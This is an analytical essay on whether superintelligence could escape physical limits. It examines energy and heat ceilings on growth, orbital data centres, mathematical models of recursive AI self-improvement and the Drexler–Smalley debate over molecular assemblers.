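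Few people denied such limits, but Yudkowsky (1999) came close in *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains*. A computer that packs too much mass into too little space collapses into a black hole. After reading a news article, Yudkowsky wrote, "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains", and imagined folding planet-sized computers into little pockets of space. He then proposed folding up the result and starting again, but admitted that he did not know whether physics would allow it. This is the strong form of the premise, and his only support for it was the news article.

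### Why exponential growth has to stop

Exponential growth must eventually flatten, as critics of singularitarianism have long argued, because a civilization can reach only a finite number of particles. Defenders often reply that the limits are so high as to be effectively infinite. The speed of light restricts how quickly a civilization can reach new particles, which makes it possible to estimate when growth must flatten.

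Suppose a civilization expands in every direction at the speed of light, and every cubic light-year it reaches is equally rich in energy and matter. After t years it occupies a sphere with a radius of t light-years, so its resources are proportional to t³ and grow at a rate of 3/t a year. That rate is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a millennium, and 0.03% after ten thousand years. Growth never stops, but its rate eventually drops below any fixed percentage. After 150 years of expansion, the energy supply grows too slowly for an economy that needs 2% more energy every year.

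Even this rate is generous, because the nearest star is more than four light-years away and no spacecraft would quite reach the speed of light. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light-years thick, so after several centuries most of the newly reached stars lie along the plane of the disc and the rate falls towards 2/t. More intelligence could improve the ships and the use of each star, but it could not change the geometry that limits the growth rate.

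### Sixty-seven years to boiling point

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated how long growing energy use would take to reach several limits. If use grows at a constant rate r, it reaches a limit after k/r years, where k is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present use. They put present use at 633 exajoules (6.33 × 10²⁰ joules) a year. The sunlight reaching the Earth supplies about 8,600 times as much, so k is about 9. The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times present use, so k is about 31. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight reaching the Earth, but energy use growing at the same rate would take only about three and a half times as long to reach it.

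A limit set by heat lies between these two. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but burning fuel or fusing hydrogen adds heat, and the planet warms until it radiates the extra. Nachtrieb and Smith calculated that the surface would reach 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, if people released about 22,000 times as much energy as they use now, so k is 10. Energy use would reach that level in a thousand years if it grew 1% a year, and in 67 years if it grew 15% a year, which is how fast they say AI's demand for power has grown in the past five years.

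The 67-year figure depends on the very strong assumption that all human energy use grows at AI's rate from the first day. AI starts from a much smaller base. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts the consumption of the world's data centres in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours, or 1.7 exajoules. Data centres growing at 15% would take about 39 years to reach 633 exajoules, which moves the heat limit from 67 years away to about 106. In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith let AI grow at 15% and everything else at 2%, and solar panels covered the Earth's surface by about 2100.

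The equations also ignore the greenhouse effect, so they imply a starting temperature of 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. Using the Earth's actual average of about 288 kelvin reduces k to roughly 9.3 and brings the limit forward by less than five years, so this error matters much less than the choice of starting point. Serious harm would come long before boiling. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would warm it by about 0.7 °C, and by the same method that point is only 27 years away at 15% growth.

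Smith works at Blue Origin, a space company that wants to serve the market for data centres in orbit, according to GeekWire. The paper calls collecting solar energy in space "the obvious next step". Readers can check the algebra themselves, so Smith's affiliation matters mainly because it may have influenced the choice of a dramatic growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith concede that higher electricity prices, more efficient chips or a shortage of training data might slow AI's growth first.

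The same formula applies to efficiency. If chips became 207 times as efficient, computing could grow by 15% a year for 36 years without using any more electricity. After that, no further efficiency gains of this kind would be possible.

### What limited data centres in 2026

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. That is growth of about 15% a year, so the rate that Nachtrieb and Smith chose is reasonable for the next few years. In 2030, data centres would still use only about 0.6% as much energy as people use today, and less than a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the supply of sunlight was not limiting their construction in 2026.

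The agency listed much more ordinary obstacles. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) that builders face delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. The projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

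In 2023, the supply of chips was a bigger obstacle than the price of energy. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years, so free power would have saved a buyer relatively little. Chip shortages also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models power and cooling as explicit caps on that process.

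A superintelligence could ease most of these obstacles by planning grids better, designing chips that need less packaging, and finding substitutes for scarce parts. But someone would still have to build the transformer factories, and that fits the weak form of the premise better than the moderate one.

### Data centres in orbit

One response to crowded grids is to move computing into orbit. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by their energy use, and one at his second level uses the entire output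 of its star. SpaceX's more practical argument, as Converge Digest summarized it, was that demand for AI was growing faster than the power, cooling and grid capacity available on Earth.

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the size of the satellites as 70 to 75 metres. Even if each were a solid square 75 metres on a side and always faced the Sun, a million of them would catch less than 8 trillion watts. That is under half the power humanity uses today and about one part in fifty trillion of the Sun's output.

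Cooling chips is harder in orbit than on the ground, where air or water can carry the heat away. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin this is about 460 watts per square metre from each side of a panel. Radiating from both sides, a single H100 would need a panel of about three quarters of a square metre, and a megawatt of chips would need about 1,100 square metres, or more if the panels absorbed heat from the Sun or Earth. At 350 kelvin the same panel would radiate 85% more heat, provided the chips could tolerate the higher temperature.

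None of this rules out orbital computing. The solar panels for a megawatt would have to be larger than the radiators, since sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre in orbit and panels convert only part of it. A swarm of small satellites also has far more surface for its volume than a Jupiter brain, so it avoids the problem Bradbury raised. And because most of the heat goes straight into space, computing in orbit would largely escape the 67-year limit. But someone has to build and launch every square metre of radiator, so the "free radiative cooling" that Nachtrieb and Smith mention as an attraction of orbit is not free.

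The FCC approved the plan on November 25, ten months after the application. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, atmospheric effects from satellites burning up, and interference with astronomy. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the company must have its first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole system by November 2040. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes remaining questions about the plan's technical feasibility. The permit took much less time than the FCC allowed for building the system, although people often expect permitting to be the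 slow part.

### How much headroom physics leaves

The strong form of the premise contradicts these results. A machine that erased bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy per bit, or a civilization still growing by 3% a year after ten thousand years of expansion, would show that thermodynamics or relativity was wrong. Someone who claims only what known physics allows must also give up the idea of growth at a steady percentage forever.

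The moderate form of the premise still holds because current practice is far below the physical limits. The table gives the gap to each limit and the time needed to close it at 15% growth a year.

| Ceiling | Multiple of present practice | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 207 (from the H100) | 36 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 8,600 | 60 |
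| Landauer minimum at room temperature (Landauer) | about 50,000 (from the H100) | 72 |
| The Sun's whole output (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 204 |
| Speed of a kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | about 2 × 10²¹ (from the H100) | about 330 |

The last column assumes that growth continues at 15%, which physics does not guarantee. The moderate form requires a superintelligence to cover these distances quickly, and whether it could depends on how long it takes to build power lines, chip factories and rockets. In 2026 building these usually took years, though people were still doing nearly all of the work.

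## Whether self-improvement can run away, 1985 to 2026

Singularitarians expect AI systems to take over the work that people were still doing in 2026, starting with the design of AI, and so to set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. AI research is a good small-scale test of the premise because it needs both thinking and chips, and only the thinking would become plentiful.

### The four-year sum

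In Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Ord credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, but Solomonoff's own model was slower and more careful.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. He then linked two processes. Money buys machines that work as computer scientists, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. Computing in turn gets cheaper faster as the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, grows. Let c be the size of that community, with the human community counting as 1. Let R be the amount of c that a year's spending would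 add at the starting price, and let A be (ln 2)/4, the rate at which costs fall at the start. Together the two processes give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. This takes less than five years with R = 1, about eleven with R = 0.1, and a little over twenty-one with R = 0.01. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore delays that date by only about 17 years.

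With R = 0.1, the value Solomonoff used for his forecast, the community takes more than five years to double. It passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity, so an observer would see nothing remarkable for most of the eleven years.

He did not believe in the infinity. When infinities like this one occur in science, he wrote, "they indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He identified the weakest assumption as the claim that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. It had done so only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. His forecast of hardware prices has held up well. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, which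 implied about $10,000 in 2025. The H100 chip, which matches a brain's computing power on one of several very uncertain estimates, cost about $30,000 in 2023. However, people achieved nearly all of that decline, so it is little evidence about the feedback loop.

### What the exponent decides

Later writers often reduce the feedback to one equation,

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A now stands for an AI system's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If r is zero, capability doesn't help at all and A rises in a straight line. If r is between zero and one, doubling A less than doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is exactly one, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is singular.

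The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 10% a year.

| r | Kind of growth | A after nine years | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1.90 | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 2.10 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 2.46 | never |
| 1.01 | singular | 2.47 | year 1,000 |
| 1.1 | singular | 2.57 | year 100 |
| 1.5 | singular | 3.31 | year 20 |
| 2 | singular | 10 | year 10 |

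Even with an exponent above one, dramatic change may be far off. At r = 1.01, the curve takes a thousand years to reach infinity, and after nine years it is less than half a percent above an ordinary exponential.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that every addition to human knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their speed. Growth under these assumptions was singular. He called the first assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it, and he tried weaker versions. Growth was exponential when speed rose in proportion to knowledge, but still singular when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

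In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that any exponent above one gives a singularity. He also found a narrow exception, in which the speed of improvement is A multiplied by a term that grows with the logarithm of A. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred an equation of this kind. According to Ord, it could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows.

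### Why the length of each turn matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. Ord points out that improvement comes in cycles, because a system can't start work on its successor until it has been designed and trained. The length of one cycle is the generation time.

If each turn of a self-improvement loop takes a year and squares capability, a starting capability of 2 grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and reaches about 10³⁰⁸ after ten years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite because there have been only ten turns, each with a finite gain. As long as the length of a turn is fixed, no rule for finite gains can make capability infinite in a finite time.

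Now suppose the first turn lasts a year, each later turn takes half as long as the one before, and capability rises by only one unit per turn. Infinitely many turns fit into two years, so capability passes every finite level before the second year ends. This growth is singular even though the gains are tiny compared with repeated squaring, but it requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. On the thirtieth turn, the system would have to design, train and test its successor in about six hundredths of a second.

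Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly for growth to become singular. If the generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without bound. The first million take about 14 years, and there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. Ord's theorem covers all these cases. Growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound, so even enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

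Every physical loop has a generation time above zero, because even a signal needs time to cross a chip. The theorem therefore counts against the strong form of the premise, at least in the version that Yudkowsky defended in 1996. Few people now defend that version, so it is more useful to ask what happens when the generation time stops falling.

In a simple example, the first turn of the loop takes twelve months, each later turn takes 10% less time, and capability doubles every turn. With no minimum turn time, capability becomes infinite after ten years. If no turn can take less than a month, the loop reaches that limit after about nine years, and capability then doubles every month. After ten years, it is more than eight billion times its starting level. A minimum turn time rules out infinite capability, but growth can still be extremely fast if the gains continue.

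Real generation times vary widely. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software wrapped around the model, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process, the first stage of a model's training, takes months. Ord allows decades for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method manufacturers use to print the finest chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

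### Ceilings and phases

Capability could also level off because it reaches a ceiling. Ord lists six:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Each unit of resources supports only so much intelligence, and the solar system has only one star.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits on computing.
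- The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that nobody puts into words.
- The process may stall earlier still because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

An intelligence explosion that stopped at the fourth or fifth of these ceilings would produce something much less impressive than one that stopped at the first. People who discuss such explosions sometimes picture the result as all-knowing because they assume that only the first ceiling would stop one.

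Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once AI does all the research, the generation time reaches its minimum and growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at the start. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling. Only the second phase resembles the runaway growth of the equations.

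Nobody could confirm singular growth by watching it, because whether growth is singular depends on what the self-improvement loop would do indefinitely. Ord shows that capability could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, although many people would take those figures as a sign of approaching it. He also warns that a slower process can be dangerous. A tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

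### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that exponential or singular growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that growth would stay fast long enough to make them several orders of magnitude more intelligent.

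Rapid growth often ends early. A 1960 model predicted that world population would reach infinity by 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that a prediction of sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad finds the philosophers' evidence thin. David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He is right, and Ord's point about finite observations leads to the same conclusion.

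Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and better researchers are still left with the harder ones. In his main example, chip research, the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling every two years rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

These figures weaken the case for an intelligence explosion much less than Thorstad supposes. Forty-three years contain about 21 doublings, so an eighteen-fold rise in effort means each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. Artificial researchers running on the improved computers could supply twice as much effort after each doubling, so the next would take 1.14/2, or 57%, as long as the one before. Diminishing returns would stop the acceleration only if each doubling needed at least twice the effort of the last, and chip research needed far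 less than that.

The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. To get singular growth, he assumed that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. He based this on Moore's law, taking the effort behind it to be roughly constant. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort was not constant, but for hardware, correcting this only lowers the exponent r from 2 to about 1.8, still well above one.

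Thorstad's second reply is that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements. The chess result depends on the scale, however. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so, as Ord notes, progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in the odds. The feedback also doesn't require each digital researcher to become more intelligent, because twice the computing power can run twice as many of them.

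Thorstad's strongest objection concerns bottlenecks. If a machine speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and a great deal of energy, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The calculation about chip research covered only the researchers, so it does not account for these bottlenecks. Extra digital engineers can finish a chip design sooner, but building the factory to make the chip still takes several years and several billion dollars.

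### Whether scarce chips would stop a software explosion

Defenders argue that self-improvement could accelerate without new chip factories. Better software lets existing chips run more AI systems that do research, and these can then improve the software again. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, with no additional chips or human researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, weighs this feedback against diminishing returns. Davidson and other colleagues published a related model in 2026. In the simplified form Ord sets out, AI labour equals the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency, and the exponent r is 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers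 duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually below one. An explosion happens if λ is greater than β. Solomonoff thought duplication would be less of a problem for machines, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than human scientists do by talking.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that models of this kind treat researchers as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks AI cannot do, and capability gains alone spread a fixed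 number of chips over more and more tasks.

Bottlenecks limit research less in this model than in Thorstad's arithmetic. Thorstad's tenfold limit assumes that nothing can make up for the slow tenth of the process. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of 0.61. At that value, AI that did nine tenths of the tasks, with unlimited computing power, would raise research capacity about 370-fold. That is still a ceiling, but it rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

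Tadepalli then estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when the total research effort to date doubles. An explosion needs both numbers to be above one. The estimates were 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. The speed of efficiency progress affected the result most. An explosion followed in none of the draws where that speed was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

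The 49% includes explosions that would take a very long time. If efficiency were the only constraint and the true value were 1.07, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last. If efficiency began by doubling once a year, it would become infinite after about 23 years. But after five years it would have doubled about five and a half times, compared with five under steady growth, and few observers could tell the difference.

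The figure also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and test ideas. Tadepalli counts only the power that runs the artificial researchers. Whitfill and Wu suggested in 2025 that adding researchers may help little without more computing power for their experiments. If so, the chance of a software explosion is lower than the model's estimate.

### McGrew's one-off jump

Bob McGrew, who ran research at OpenAI until 2024, believes that experiments were already the bottleneck there, according to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with the No Priors podcast. In his experience, the number, location and networking of the graphics chips held back the models, rather than the number of researchers. McGrew says it is plainly wrong to reason, as many people in Silicon Valley do, that automating half of AI research would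 double the speed of progress, automating 90% would make it ten times faster, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times faster.

McGrew estimates that laboratories make about 35% of the discoveries their chips allow, and that fully automated research might raise this to 90%. That would be a powerful one-time improvement, which he compares to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. It would multiply discoveries by about 2.6, and even perfect use of the chips would multiply them by less than three. Further progress would then require more chips. McGrew adds that an AI able to design a Dyson sphere would still need bulldozers to clear the ground for its data centres and to build the factory that makes bulldozers.

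McGrew's testimony is valuable because he had to allocate the chips. He now runs Arda, a start-up that automates factories, so he also has a commercial reason to stress the physical world. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that the best possible use of a chip is fixed. If a new training method halves the computing power that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the old 100% is no longer the maximum. Tadepalli found this kind of efficiency progress very uncertain. Such gains help less if researchers can trust only experiments on the scale of the newest models, because those experiments have tended to grow as fast as the budget allows.

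If McGrew is right, AI research supports the weak form of the premise, because intelligence closes part of a gap quickly and further progress then depends on another input. A software explosion would support the moderate form, but only for software. Even if programs ran a thousand times more efficiently, somebody would still have to build the mines and power stations.

### What measurement shows so far

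A company's own account of how far AI speeds up its research can be weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

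Even a reliable measurement might not settle the dispute. If a company's research doubled in speed, that would be consistent with both McGrew's single jump of about 2.6 times and the beginning of an explosion. It also would not show what the loop would do with a fixed number of chips, unless the company had stopped buying more.

A growth rate can also rise because the mix of companies changes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth looked faster than exponential because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew. Without a real acceleration, the combined rate would stop rising at about tenfold.

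Measures of capability need similar care. METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task it completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli reports that the horizon of the leading models on METR's software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. In 2024 Thorstad challenged defenders to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially, and the time horizon is a good candidate. Ord cautions that an infinite time horizon would not require infinite intelligence. A system that never made a mistake on the kinds of task in the test would have one, but it might still learn slowly or have no original ideas.

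Ord proposes that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training where models practise on problems with checkable answers. These figures would help show which of the two accounts is right. If McGrew is right, generation times will stop falling once AI has made good use of the existing chips, and progress will depend on deliveries of new ones. If software can run away on its own, generation times should keep falling for several more generations, even at a company whose chip supply has stopped growing.

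## Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 to 2026

If chip deliveries limit self-improvement, as McGrew believes, a machine that could copy itself and make chips from cheap chemicals would remove the limit. Drexler proposed such a machine in *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and called it an assembler. It would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together in chosen positions, one after another. Machinery of this kind is called molecular nanotechnology, and nobody had built any by December 2026.

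Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler's assemblers were expected to build anything with absolute precision, give people something close to immortality and open up the solar system. Kurzweil relied on such machines for much of his forecast, and they also appear in many scenarios of human extinction.

### What a self-copying machine would change

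In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated that the simplest independent assembler would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and copy itself in about 100 seconds at best. At that rate, 59 doublings would produce a kilogram of assemblers in about an hour and forty minutes, and ten more would produce a tonne.

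A chip factory takes years to build. With assemblers, a superintelligence would need only a design, raw materials and energy, and it could produce the designs itself. Thinking would then substitute easily for factories and machine tools, the inputs that McGrew and Thorstad expect to limit a superintelligence. This is probably the best argument for the moderate form of the premise, because it explains how so many limits could be removed quickly. It does not support the strong form, since an assembler would obey the known laws of nature. The physicist Richard Feynman made this point in a 1959 talk that Kurzweil quotes in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. As far as Feynman could see, the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom".

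### Building by mechanical placement

Chemists usually mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler wanted to choose where each reaction happens, using a method he called mechanosynthesis. A tool holds a small reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms. An arm pushes the fragment against a chosen spot on the workpiece until a new bond forms, so the fragment is briefly attached at both ends. When the arm pulls back, one of the bonds breaks. If it is the bond between tool and fragment, the fragment stays on the workpiece. If it is the new bond, the workpiece is unchanged. If it is a bond deeper in the workpiece, the tool carries off part of the workpiece.

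The arm also has to hold still while heat shakes it. The typical error in its position is √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is typically off by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer is typically off by about 0.2 nanometres and could easily hit the wrong atom. This is one reason Drexler's designs use diamond and similar materials rather than proteins, which are soft.

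In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler developed the idea into a design for a factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry molecules to tiny devices that join them into parts, and larger devices would assemble the parts into products, including more factories. Smaller moving parts can work faster, so he calculated that shrinking machinery by a factor of a million would multiply its output per kilogram by a million. He expected each device to perform about a million operations a second, as reliably as a computer switches its bits.

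### Energy and waste heat

Drexler estimated that making a kilogram of carbon-rich product would release about 100 million joules of heat, unless engineers made efficiency a main aim. A kilogram of assemblers that copied itself in 100 seconds would therefore give off a million watts of heat. An H100 chip and its board, which weigh about as much, give off 700 watts. A desktop factory would need either an extraordinary cooling system or to work far more slowly than its moving parts would allow.

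Energy would also stay scarce. If people devoted all the energy they now use, 633 exajoules a year, to making things at 100 million joules per kilogram, they could make about 6.3 billion tonnes a year, compared with the roughly 30 billion tonnes of concrete the world uses annually. Diamond products could be much lighter than the things they replaced, so this might still be a very rich world, but people or assemblers would have to build the power stations.

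Freitas applied the same reasoning to the whole planet, because people feared that assemblers might copy themselves out of control. The Earth can lose extra heat only by getting hotter. If the assemblers' last doubling releases a total heat E, and the planet's temperature must not rise above T, the doubling takes at least

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S),

where R is the Earth's radius, S is the sunlight it absorbs, σ is the constant in the radiation law and ε, which Freitas set at 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. He took E to be about 5 × 10²³ joules, the heat from processing five trillion tonnes of material. If the planet warms by 4 °C, it can shed roughly an extra 10¹⁶ watts, and the last doubling takes about 20 months instead of 100 seconds. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, had already used the Earth's heat balance to derive a limit on the total mass of nanomachines that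 could run at once.

Greater intelligence could raise this speed limit by wasting less energy. Drexler thought that nearly reversible methods might in theory release only 100,000 joules per kilogram, which would cut the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and nobody knows how to make one today. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle calculated that their first-generation assembler would use between 3.8 and 15 billion joules per kilogram. That is much more than Freitas had assumed, and it would stretch the 20 months to between 60 and 250 years.

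### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He thought an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom near the reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, enough of them could not fit into a space about a nanometre across, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also bond to the atoms they carried and not release them, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. Smalley concluded that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

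Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted to position whole molecules, whose atoms need no separate fingers because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes work without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells. This answers the fat fingers objection. It is a weaker answer to the sticky fingers objection, because a tool does bond to the molecule it carries, and whether it releases that molecule depends on which bond breaks first.

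Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers used something like enzymes, he wrote, they would have to work in water and could not make silicon crystals, steel, copper or most other materials of modern technology. If they worked dry, they would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already grow diamond and semiconductors from vapour. In his last letter, Smalley insisted that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

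Smalley never explained why precise chemistry requires a liquid. In a June 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the claim about water. Drexler left a gap too. When Smalley asked how an assembler would detect errors and replace damaged parts, Drexler named computers, conveyors and spare capacity and referred him to *Nanosystems*. He supported his claim about reliability with calculations but no experiment. Smalley closed by accusing Drexler of having scared children.

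### The call for experiments

In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme at Congress's request. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* quotes its findings at length. The reviewers thought it difficult to predict which reactions assemblers could perform, how fast, how efficiently and with how many errors. They "did not learn of verifiable results of experimentation" that would support a prediction, and they recommended doing experiments. Their judgement was fair, and it supported neither the view that assemblers were a matter of time nor Smalley's view that they were impossible.

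The physicist Richard Jones accepted that molecular machines are possible, since every cell is full of them, but doubted that they would look like shrunken factories. At the scale of molecules, everything shakes and surfaces stick together. Cells make use of this, for example when jostling helps proteins fold into shape, whereas Drexler's machines would have to resist it. In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2008), Jones doubted that tiny gears with curved surfaces would keep their shape, because the atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves. He also expected a great deal of friction, because very small parts have so much surface area relative to their volume.

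The physics that helps molecular machines work in cells hinders stiff, dry gears. This weakens the argument that because cells have molecular machines, we could build better ones from diamond, but it doesn't show that stiff, dry machinery is impossible.

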